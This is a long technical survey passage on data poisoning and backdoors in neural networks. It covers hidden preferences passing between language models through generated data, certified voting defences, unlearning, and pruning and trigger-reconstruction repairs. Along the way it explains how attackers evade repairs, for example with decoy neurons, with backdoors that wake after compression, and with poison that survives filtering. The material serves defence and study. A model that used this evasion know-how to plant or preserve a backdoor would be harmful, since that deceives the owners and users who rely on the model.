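Text generated by a language model can pass on traits that it never mentions, which is a risk for an owner who uses it to make up for a shortage of trustworthy data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who instructed one model to be obsessed with, say, cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on the numbers alone, sometimes developed a preference for cats as well. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

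The original effect also largely disappeared when the two models came from different families, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that taking data from an unrelated model is still not safe. They fine-tuned several models on ordinary-looking questions and answers written by a model with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The preference passed into models from other families, including GPT-4.1. They measured the ASR as the share of 50 questions about the model's favourites that it answered with the attacker's choice.

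Draganov and colleagues tried 11 data-level defences, and none stopped the attack reliably. A language model told exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which a similar judge wrongly flagged clean data. GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers after this filtering, and in 44% after another model had paraphrased every answer in the dataset. Models trained on clean data hardly ever named it. The only clear success was a classifier that eliminated the effect for one of four targets, but the researchers had trained it on real samples of the poison, which no actual defender would have. A version of the attack with a trigger, in which mentions of Reagan made the models favour Catholicism, also survived filtering and paraphrasing.

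Unlike in the 250-document experiments, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, while those with a trigger were half poisoned. Mixing in data from independent sources should therefore weaken this attack, although it does little against the gibberish backdoor. All the models in the study had already learned language from other data. The researchers suspect that the preference is passed on through associations that models share after such training. If so, a network with random weights would be less susceptible at first, but they did not test one.

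Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with audits of the whole dataset and of the trained model. For generated data, the record should identify the model that produced it. The backdoored network is an especially poor source of retraining data, even if its answers look harmless.

### Retraining only the parts that held poison

If an owner expects to find more poison later, it makes sense to organise the new training run so that the next removal takes less computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated"). SISA was designed to remove personal data that people withdraw. The paper explicitly leaves poisoning aside because SISA's guarantee is stricter than a defence against poison needs to be.

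The owner divides the training data at random into S parts, called shards, and trains a separate submodel on each shard alone. Each submodel receives its shard in slices, and the owner saves its weights before adding each new slice. The submodels answer questions by vote. To remove an example, the owner finds the shard that contains it, returns to the weights saved before its slice was added, and retrains from there without the example. The other submodels need no retraining because they were not trained on the example. This achieves exact unlearning, unlike methods that only adjust the existing weights to counteract the poison.

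For one example and 20 shards, the owner repeats at most a twentieth of the training. The saving shrinks quickly when there are many examples to remove. A given shard escapes all K of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. If N is the size of the dataset, the expected number of examples to train on again is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K,

not counting the savings from slices. With S = 20 and K = 250, the probability that a given shard escapes is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about three in a million. The 250 poisoned documents have almost certainly reached every shard, and the owner has to retrain the whole system. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three deletions per shard, beyond which SISA is no faster than ordinary retraining. For 250 documents, an owner would need more than 83 shards.

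More shards mean less data for each submodel. Even on simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA removed 39 examples only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and its top-5 accuracy was 19 percentage points lower. In a test with ten shards, starting all the submodels from one network pretrained on public data reduced the accuracy loss to a few points. However, a backdoor in that shared network would be in every submodel, and deleting examples from the shards would not remove it.

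Random division spreads suspect examples across many shards, so it is a poor choice for an owner who has some idea where poison might come from. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the examples that people are most likely to withdraw, so that most shards never need retraining. An owner with provenance records could group the least trusted sources in the same way, although SISA can remove only poison that somebody has found.

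### Outvoting poison that nobody has found

Splitting the data can also protect against undiscovered poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved how much poison a vote among submodels can tolerate. Their method assigns each training example to one of k groups by applying a fixed rule to the example's contents, trains one classifier on each group, and returns the answer with the most votes.

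A poisoned example that the attacker adds ends up in exactly one group and can change at most one submodel's vote. In the worst case, that submodel switches from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. Let c be the winning class, n_c its number of votes, and c′ any other class. The answer is then certain to stay the same as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

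ρ = ⌊ (n_c − max(n_c′ + [c′ < c])) / 2 ⌋.

The maximum is over all the other classes. The term [c′ < c] equals 1 if class c′ has a lower number than c and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the class with the lower number. The brackets around the whole expression mean rounding down.

Suppose that 1,000 submodels vote 700 to 200 for "stop sign" over "speed limit", with the other 100 votes scattered. The gap is 500, so adding up to 250 examples cannot change the answer (249 if "speed limit" would win a tie). Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, so the limit for altered examples is about half as high. The owner can calculate the limit, ρ, from the votes of the possibly poisoned submodels without knowing which examples are bad. If the attacker planted no more than ρ examples, the system gives the same answer it would have given without the poison.

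The guarantee also covers inputs that contain a trigger, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the trigger must not work on a model trained without poison. The vote therefore does not prevent errors that a sticker causes even in a clean classifier. To make the proof hold, Levine and Feizi also sort the examples and fix the random seeds, so that the order in which the data arrives does not affect the result. This prevents the reordering attack that Shumailov and colleagues used, provided that the owner runs the training.

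This method reduces accuracy. The table gives results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column shows how many examples can be added or removed before fewer than half of the test images have a correct answer that the proof covers.

| Dataset | Submodels | Training examples for each | Accuracy of one submodel | Accuracy of the vote | Poison tolerated |
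|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The tolerance can never exceed half the number of submodels, so a strong guarantee needs many of them. But each submodel then has less training data, and on harder tasks the votes become so divided that the guarantee shrinks again. With 1,000 submodels on CIFAR-10, fewer than half of the answers were correct. A vote of 700 to 200 is realistic only for an easy task or a very large dataset. The best result for traffic signs covers 20 poisoned examples, whereas an attacker who poisons 1% of the 39,209 training images plants nearly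 400. The system may well withstand more poisoned examples than the proof covers, because the proof assumes that a single one can completely control a submodel.

Levine and Feizi get much better results against attackers who can change labels but not images, because each submodel can then learn from all the images and needs only the labels of its own group. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 1,000 submodels was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels. This method does not help against attacks that also alter the images, like the one on the road-sign classifier.

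*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by controlling how each example is shared among several submodels. Further gains may be small. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true and the submodels learn from as few examples as any method can.

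The guarantee applies to classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Two language models can give equally good replies with hardly a sentence in common, so there are no matching answers to count. The submodels could vote on each next token instead, but the guarantee would have to hold for every token, and every submodel would have to run each time. The submodels would also be very small. Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens for their largest model, which would give each of 1,000 submodels 260 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters, a thousandth of the original size.

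## Pruning the network: Fine-Pruning and its successors

An owner without enough trustworthy data to retrain can try to repair the existing weights. In 2018 Liu and colleagues tested pruning as a repair on three networks that they had backdoored themselves. One recognised the faces of 1,283 people, and a particular pair of sunglasses made it identify any wearer as one chosen person. Another recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it report each digit as the next one up. The third detected road signs, like the network Gu and colleagues attacked, and a Post-it note was meant to make it give any wrong label.

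In all three networks, some neurons stayed close to zero on clean inputs and became active when the trigger was present. Their method, Fine-Pruning, prunes the last convolutional layer, least active neurons first, until clean accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen limit, and then fine-tunes the network on clean examples. (In such layers, Liu and colleagues and the later papers use "neuron" for a whole channel.)

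Liu and colleagues first tried pruning without the final fine-tuning. The first neurons they removed were idle on every input, so nothing changed. After removing between 68% and 82% of the layer, depending on the network, they reached neurons that responded only to the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply. Clean accuracy began to fall only when they removed neurons needed for the ordinary task. When they limited the loss of accuracy to 4%, the ASR fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for digits and from 98% to 35% for road signs.

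### An attack adapted to pruning

Liu and colleagues then adapted the attack to evade their own defence. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons and trains the rest on poisoned data, so that the clean task and the backdoor have to share neurons. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay idle. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first will remove the decoys and leave the backdoor intact.

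In the face network, the attack success rate (ASR) now fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the digit network, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

Fine-Pruning adds fine-tuning to counter an attack adapted to evade pruning. The adapted attack puts the backdoor into neurons that are active on clean examples, which pruning spares but fine-tuning changes. Fine-tuning alone is not enough, because an ordinary backdoor can survive it in neurons that are inactive on clean examples. A neuron in these networks outputs max(0, s), where s is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If s is negative for every clean example, the output stays at zero when the weights change slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, and training on clean data does not alter the neuron. Pruning removes these inactive neurons.

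The table shows the ASR, followed by clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network and attack | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Faces, adapted | 99.8% (97.4%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.7%) |
| Digits, ordinary | 77.0% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2.0% (98.8%) |
| Digits, adapted | 78.0% (98.8%) | 52.0% (98.8%) | 0% (98.6%) |
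| Road signs, ordinary | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |
| Road signs, adapted | 89.9% (82.0%) | 41.9% (87.2%) | 36.6% (87.4%) |

Fine-Pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row, and it took minutes, while training a large image network from scratch could take days. The road-sign results are less reassuring. Any wrong label counts as a successful attack in that test, so some of the remaining errors are ordinary mistakes. However, the clean road-sign network in the original experiment scored only 8.9% on the same measure.

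### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Low activation on clean data is only indirect evidence that a neuron belongs to a backdoor, and the decoys show how easily an attacker can falsify it. In 2021 Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, proposed a more direct test. They left the images alone and disturbed the neurons. If a neuron has weights w, a constant b and inputs h, its disturbed output is

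σ((1 + δ) w·h + (1 + ξ) b),

where σ is the neuron's activation function and δ and ξ are small numbers between −ε and ε. For every neuron in the network at once, Wu and Wang searched for the values of δ and ξ that most increased the loss on clean images. A clean network made some errors under this treatment. Backdoored networks made more, and they gave most of the misclassified images the attacker's label although no trigger was present. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a neuron belonging to the backdoor sits just below the point where it becomes active, and slightly larger weights can push it over.

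Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and solves

min over m of [ α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ].

L is the loss on clean data, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second keeps it accurate even under the worst disturbance, which favours low masks for the neurons that do the most damage when disturbed. The algorithm alternates between a step that worsens the disturbance and a step that improves the masks. After 2,000 rounds, it removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and restores the rest to full strength, without any fine-tuning. The network used in the paper, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn and a small amount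 of data is enough.

Wu and Wang tested Adversarial Neuron Pruning on six backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers with 500 clean images, 1% of the training set. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.5%. Fine-Pruning with the same images left an average ASR of 21.3%. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate reduced the average ASR to 3.0%, but accuracy fell to 87.0%.

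However, the result depends on the settings, and clean accuracy is little help in choosing them. One of the six triggers was a random pattern blended over the whole image. With ε = 0.4, ANP reduced its ASR to 0.46% and left an accuracy of 93.4%. With ε = 0.1, the ASR was still 65% and the accuracy was 93.6%. An owner who does not know the trigger would see only the accuracies and slightly prefer the second network. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a backdoor the defender already knows, since the same values worked for several attacks in their tests.

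### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, select what to prune by damaging the network and watching how it recovers. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) first trains the network in reverse on clean images, changing all the weights θ to increase the loss, until its accuracy is no better than guessing. Call the damaged weights θ̂. The method then freezes them and gives each filter, the set of weights that produces one channel, a mask between 0 and 1. All the masks start at 1, and training adjusts them to solve

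min over m of L(m ⊙ θ̂)

on the same clean images. The filters whose masks have fallen furthest are the suspects, and RNP removes them from the original, undamaged network.

Recovery has to be limited to masks, which can only turn filters down, because if it could change every weight, it would simply undo the damage. After the first stage, the network tends to give every clean image the attacker's label, so recovery reduces the loss by turning down the filters that push towards that label. When Li and colleagues skipped the damage and only trained masks, the ASR stayed above 90%. Skipping the recovery and pruning on the basis of the damage alone largely removed the backdoors, but accuracy fell to between 12% and 41%.

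It is less clear why the damage exposes the backdoor. Li and colleagues argue that reverse training on clean images mainly affects the neurons for the clean task and leaves the backdoor neurons almost untouched. Lin, Liu and colleagues measured the weight changes in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) and found something close to the opposite. The neurons whose weights changed most during reverse training on clean images also changed most during reverse training on poisoned images. So RNP may work for a different reason than the one Li and colleagues give.

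On 12 backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers, again with 500 clean images, RNP reduced the average ASR from 96.3% to 5.0% and accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. It had to remove only a few neurons. For the patch trigger of Gu and colleagues, removing 41 neurons reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.2%, but removing only 23 left it at 81%. The accuracies of the two pruned networks differed by just 0.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues recommend pruning until accuracy has fallen by about two points. That removes enough neurons in this case, but an owner cannot confirm that it does in another.

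With 5,000 clean images instead of 500, RNP reduced the accuracy of some networks from nearly 90% to below 30%. Li and colleagues suspect that it had started to remove neurons needed for the clean task. RNP also worked poorly on EfficientNet, a compact architecture with few spare neurons, reducing its accuracy from about 76% to about 66%.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes the most recent method in this line, which combines pruning with a change to the network's scores. The method is based on the fact that a trigger works by raising the score, or logit, of the attacker's class above all the others. If that class normally scores far below the top class, the trigger may no longer raise it enough to rank first.

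The method first has to find the attacker's class. Like RNP, it trains a copy of the network in reverse on clean images, and it picks the class to which the damaged copy gives the highest average log-probability. This identified the right class in all of their tests. For each clean image from another class, the next stage adds the penalty

max(0, z_c − max(z_j) + 3)

to the loss, where z_c is the logit of the suspect class c and the inner maximum runs over all other classes j. The penalty disappears once the suspect class is at least three units behind the leader. During this stage, training ignores the correct labels of images from class c, since learning them could strengthen the backdoor. A further term keeps the remaining classes apart.

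The last stage is pruning. The network's final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. Yang and colleagues compare the weights for class c before and after the previous stage, set the features whose weights changed most to zero for all classes, and briefly fine-tune the rest on clean images. Removing these features is meant to stop the backdoor from returning during fine-tuning.

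With 1% clean data, the average ASR across nine ordinary backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers fell from 96.8% to 0.5%, and accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. On ImageNet, the ASR fell from 94.2% to 0.7%. According to the paper's abstract, 0.1% clean data is enough. The evidence is a smaller test on two of the backdoors with 10 to 2,500 clean images, where even 10 images reduced the ASR to about 0.5%.

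Yang and colleagues also tested backdoors that stay dormant until the owner compresses the network. In one, the trigger worked on 0.4% of images before compression and on 99.99% after the owner pruned half of the network to save memory. Pruning can therefore activate a backdoor as well as disable it, if the attacker has prepared for it. Applying Logit-Margin Repulsion before compression reduced the ASR afterwards to 1.5%, whereas Fine-Pruning left it at 83%. However, Logit-Margin Repulsion looks for a single suspect class, so it does not suit an attack meant to cause any wrong label, like the one on the road-sign detector.

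### When one neuron serves both tasks

A better selection rule helps only if there are neurons that the owner can afford to lose. Take a small classifier with four neurons whose activations are h₁ to h₄. It computes the score

h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − h₄

and answers "stop" if the score is above zero and "speed limit" otherwise.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (50% of clean inputs) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Stop |
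| Clear speed-limit sign (40%) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Speed limit |
| Faded speed-limit sign (10%) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | Speed limit |
| Stop sign with sticker | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | Speed limit |

The classifier classifies every clean input correctly, and the sticker always triggers the backdoor. The network uses neuron 4 both to recognise faded speed-limit signs and to detect the sticker.

A defender who prunes by activation removes neuron 3 first, because it is always idle, and nothing changes. Neuron 4 is next because its average activation on clean inputs is only 0.2. Without it, the stop sign with the sticker scores 2 and is classified correctly, so the ASR falls from 100% to 0%. But faded speed-limit signs now score 1, which means "stop", and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. If the defender accepts an accuracy loss of at most 4%, neuron 4 has to stay, and the ASR remains at 100%.

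No other choice of neurons does better. As long as neuron 4 remains, the sticker still determines the network's answer. Removing neuron 1 as well would correct the answers for faded signs, but then the network would never answer "stop". If the sticker had activated neuron 3 instead, pruning would have removed the backdoor without introducing errors.

Multiplying neuron 4's weight by 0.6 could solve the problem. Faded signs would then score −0.2 and the stop sign with the sticker would score 0.2, so the network would classify both correctly. But clean data gives no reason to make this change, because the only clean inputs that activate neuron 4 are the faded signs, and a larger weight makes the network more certain about those. Finding the right adjustment requires some knowledge of the trigger.

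Real networks show signs of the same overlap. One of the 12 backdoors that Li and colleagues tested was designed to make the internal features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. ANP reduced accuracy on that network from 94.7% to 82.0% and still left an ASR of 74.8%. RNP removed this backdoor, but it did worse when the attacker poisoned fewer images. With 250 poisoned images in the training set instead of 5,000, it removed the patch backdoor but reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 56.3%, and fine-tuning restored accuracy only to 77.3%. Li and colleagues think that a backdoor learned from few examples is more thoroughly mixed in with the clean neurons.

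Lin and colleagues expect the most suspicious neurons to contribute to clean accuracy too, so they set only the most-changed weights within each of those neurons to zero, rather than pruning the whole neuron. In the example, this would work if the signals from the sticker and the faded signs reached neuron 4 through different weights.

### The comparison of 122,236 experiments

The papers on ANP, RNP and Logit-Margin Repulsion all report tests of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% clean data, so their average ASRs can be compared.

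| Method | ANP paper (6 backdoors) | RNP paper (12 backdoors) | Logit-Margin paper (9 backdoors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.6% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 56.5% | 24.6% |
| ANP | 1.2% | 14.3% | – |
| RNP | – | 5.0% | 13.6% |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | – | – | 0.5% |

ANP and RNP each did much better in the paper that introduced it than in the next one. The choice of backdoors explains only part of the difference. For one backdoor triggered by a change in the image's style, Li and colleagues report an ASR of 4.6% after RNP, while Yang and colleagues report 99.9%.

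*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) provides a more informative, independent comparison of 16 repair methods, based on 122,236 experiments. The experiments covered eight backdoors, three datasets, four architectures and three poisoning rates, with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class available to the defender. Most methods used the default settings of a public benchmark or of their original paper. This may put a method that needs careful tuning at a disadvantage, but an owner who cannot measure the ASR would face the same disadvantage.

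They conclude that the newer methods have improved on the two from 2018, Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning, by less than most papers claim. No later pruning method had better median results than Fine-Pruning, though ANP and three others came close. RNP left a high median ASR and did consistently worse than ANP, the reverse of the ranking its inventors reported. Only two of the methods based on fine-tuning beat the plain version: FT-SAM, which looks for weights that still work when slightly disturbed, and SAU, which trains the network on artificial triggers. Both lost more clean accuracy. Logit-Margin Repulsion appeared too late for the comparison, so the only figures for it come from its inventors.

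Matching Fine-Pruning is not a high standard, because although its median ASR was low, the backdoor largely survived in a considerable number of cases. Most methods gave widely varying results even against the simple patch of Gu and colleagues, the oldest attack in the set. Lin and colleagues found the same inconsistency with 5% clean data. Fine-Pruning left the patch backdoor with an ASR of 57.1%, while fine-tuning alone reduced it to 1.5%. Neither had much effect on a trigger blended over the whole image. In the original experiments, Fine-Pruning had never done worse than fine-tuning.

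Pruning's one practical advantage in the large comparison was that most pruning methods lost little performance when clean images were scarce, while fine-tuning methods lost a good deal of clean accuracy. An owner with only two clean images per class has few options besides pruning.

Dunnett and colleagues also measured how often a repaired network gives triggered images their correct label. A low ASR does not guarantee this when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. If the repaired network classifies a stop sign with a trigger sticker as a warning sign instead of a speed-limit sign, the ASR counts the attack as failed, but a car relying on the network still does not stop. Most methods, including FT-SAM and SAU, did poorly on this test.

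### What pruning guarantees

None of these methods comes with a proof that it removes backdoors. Liu and colleagues explain why Fine-Pruning is hard to prove effective. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and the backdoor survives if a nearby solution fits the clean data and still contains it. They could not rule out that an attacker could find such a starting point. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, and point out that with enough noise this becomes retraining from scratch. They leave open how much noise is needed to erase a backdoor.

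The experiments measure ASR for particular triggers, in networks where the researchers had planted the backdoor and could test it. RNP's 0.2% applies to one patch in one classifier. A different trigger in that classifier could have a higher ASR, and so could the same patch after further training, which can bring a backdoor back. Pruning offers no guarantee comparable to that of Levine and Feizi's voting method, so an owner who prunes a downloaded network can measure its clean accuracy but gets no upper limit on how often the attacker's trigger still works.

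## Unlearning the trigger: Neural Cleanse and its successors

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed that an owner who does not know the trigger can often reconstruct a working one from the network itself. The owner can then measure the reconstructed trigger's attack success rate (ASR) and train the network to ignore that trigger. The method requires some clean, correctly labeled images. It also assumes that the trigger sends images of any kind to one class chosen by the attacker, so it does not suit an attack meant to cause any wrong label.

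### Reconstructing the trigger

A pattern has to cover a large part of an image to make a clean road-sign classifier label every image "speed limit", but a sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor for that label. For each class, Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest pattern that sends all images to that class, and compares the sizes to find any that are unusually small.

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which is an image of the same size as the input, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

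x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel keeps its colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. For each class t, the search solves

min over m, Δ of [ ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m| ]

over the clean images. Here f is the network, ℓ is the loss for the label t, and |m| is the sum of all the values in the mask. The first term makes the trigger effective and the second keeps it small. The search works like training, except that it adjusts m and Δ and leaves the weights alone. It also adjusts λ as it goes, so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

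The next step is to look for a class with an abnormally small mask. Suppose that a classifier has seven classes and the search finds masks of sizes 12, 70, 75, 82, 88, 92 and 104. The median is 82. The distances from the median are 70, 12, 7, 0, 6, 10 and 22, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 10. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

distance from the median / (1.4826 × MAD).

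The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The class with the mask of size 12 has an index of 70 / 14.8, or about 4.7, and the class with the next smallest mask has an index of 0.8. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so only the first class is flagged. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, that class would score only 2.1, because its outlying mask size inflates the standard deviation.

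Wang and colleagues tested this on six backdoored networks. They planted four of the backdoors themselves by poisoning the training data, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. One of these networks recognised handwritten digits, one recognised German road signs, and two recognised faces, of 65 and 1,283 people. The other two networks came from earlier work on the Trojan attack, which uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons in the network. Both recognised 2,622 people, and their triggers, a square and a watermark, each covered 7% of the image.

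All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3 for at least one class, while their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. In the network that recognizes 1,283 people, the test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor. Chance would produce roughly that many, since about 2% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. Searching all of this network's classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 1.3 hours when the search stopped early for unpromising classes.

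### Training the network to ignore it

To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took a sample of a tenth of the original training images. For the smaller face network, which had few training images, they used all of them. They added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the sample, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the network for a single pass. For comparison, they repeated this with the attacker's real trigger and with no trigger. The table gives the ASR of the real trigger in each case.

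| Network | Before repair | Unlearning with reconstructed trigger | Unlearning with real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| German road signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces (65 people) | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Trojan square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Trojan watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

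The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, for road signs. The repair took between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation of retraining from scratch. Fine-tuning on clean images alone hardly helped the first four networks, which also needed training on images with the trigger, but it produced most of the improvement in the two Trojan networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan backdoors depend on a few specially adjusted neurons, which any further training disturbs.

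Neural Cleanse also used the reconstructed trigger for pruning. It ranked neurons by how much more active they were on triggered images than on clean ones, and removed the highest-ranked first. In the road-sign network, pruning had to remove nearly 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer to bring the ASR close to zero, which lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better. In all four networks with a white square, it reduced the ASR to below 1%, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points. So pruning can match unlearning on these backdoors and sometimes reduces accuracy less, but the owner has to find the right layer.

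The result for the Trojan square shows the risk of judging a repair by the reconstructed trigger. After the researchers pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on 10.1% of images, but the real one still worked on 87.3%. An owner who could test only the reconstruction would have believed that the backdoor was nearly gone. The two triggers activated different neurons. In the networks with a white square, the reconstruction appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the original. In the Trojan networks, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was six to eleven times smaller. Unlearning worked better despite this mismatch because it can change any weight that helps the trigger and is not limited to a list of neurons.

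### Triggers that the search misses

The outlier test misses large triggers because their masks are as big as those of classes without a backdoor. In the road-sign network, Wang and colleagues could not detect a white square larger than 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces, where a false trigger for a class without a backdoor has to be much larger.

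An attacker can also plant many backdoors so that none of them stands out. The outlier test became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 road-sign classes were infected, although the search still reconstructed the right triggers. An owner can instead skip the test and unlearn the reconstructed trigger of every class, which reduced the average ASR to 2.8% even when all 43 classes had a backdoor. When nine squares in different positions all led to the same class, one search found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and unlearning reduced the ASR of all nine to below 5%.

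Some triggers work only on images of certain classes, such as a sticker that affects only stop signs. Finding these requires a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, or 1,806 searches instead of 43 for the road signs. Wang and colleagues tried this successfully on one pair of digits.

The more serious limitation is that the formula for x′ uses the same mask and pattern for every image. It can describe a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, but at 10% strength in a 32×32 image the mask has size 102, compared with 16 for a 4×4 sticker. It cannot describe a trigger that slightly bends the lines of each image, because the change to each pixel then depends on the picture. It also cannot describe a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a certain person's name in a film review, which can appear in many spellings and positions. In text, a search also cannot change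 a word by a small amount to test whether the loss falls.

*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) provides indirect evidence that such triggers would be difficult even for a defender who knew them. Yu compared the internal features of the same images with and without the trigger, computed the main direction in which the trigger moves them, and removed that direction from the features. This worked mainly for a patch. The ASR was still 68% with a bending trigger, 89% with a blended pattern and 94% with a wave pattern. Yu's explanation for the failures is that removing the direction lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises the score of its best rival, but the answer changes only if the two effects together exceed the lead that the trigger gave the attacker's class. Yu removed a direction rather than training with the trigger, so the test does not show that unlearning would fail too.

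Yu also points out that a repair can reach a low ASR by damaging the network's ability to recognize the attacker's target class. A network that never predicts "speed limit" has an ASR of zero for that class, and its overall accuracy barely drops if the task has many classes. An owner should therefore check accuracy on the suspect class separately.

### Trigger shifting

ASR can also fall because triggered inputs now get some other wrong answer, as the comparison by Dunnett and colleagues showed. *UPGP* (2026) describes an unlearning method that adjusts each training step so that, to a first approximation, it leaves the loss on normal images unchanged. Over six backdoors and two network architectures, the average ASR fell by 96.3 percentage points, but the share of triggered images classified correctly rose by only 83.7 points. If both figures refer to the same images, about one triggered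 image in eight went from the attacker's class to another wrong one. Some of these will be ordinary errors that the backdoor had masked.

The problem is worse with gradient ascent, a common method of unlearning that trains the network against the poisoned examples. Neural Cleanse lowers the loss for the correct label. Gradient ascent raises the loss for the attacker's label, by minimising

L(clean examples, correct labels) − L(triggered examples, attacker's label).

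This tells the network which answer to avoid but not which one to give. Let z_k be the score of class k, p_k its probability, and a the attacker's class. The loss for a triggered example is −log p_a, and its derivatives are

∂L/∂z_a = p_a − 1 and ∂L/∂z_k = p_k for every other class k.

A step that raises this loss therefore lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises every other class's score in proportion to that class's current probability. The second most probable class gains the most, whether or not it is correct. The process also has no natural stopping point, because −log p_a can grow without limit.

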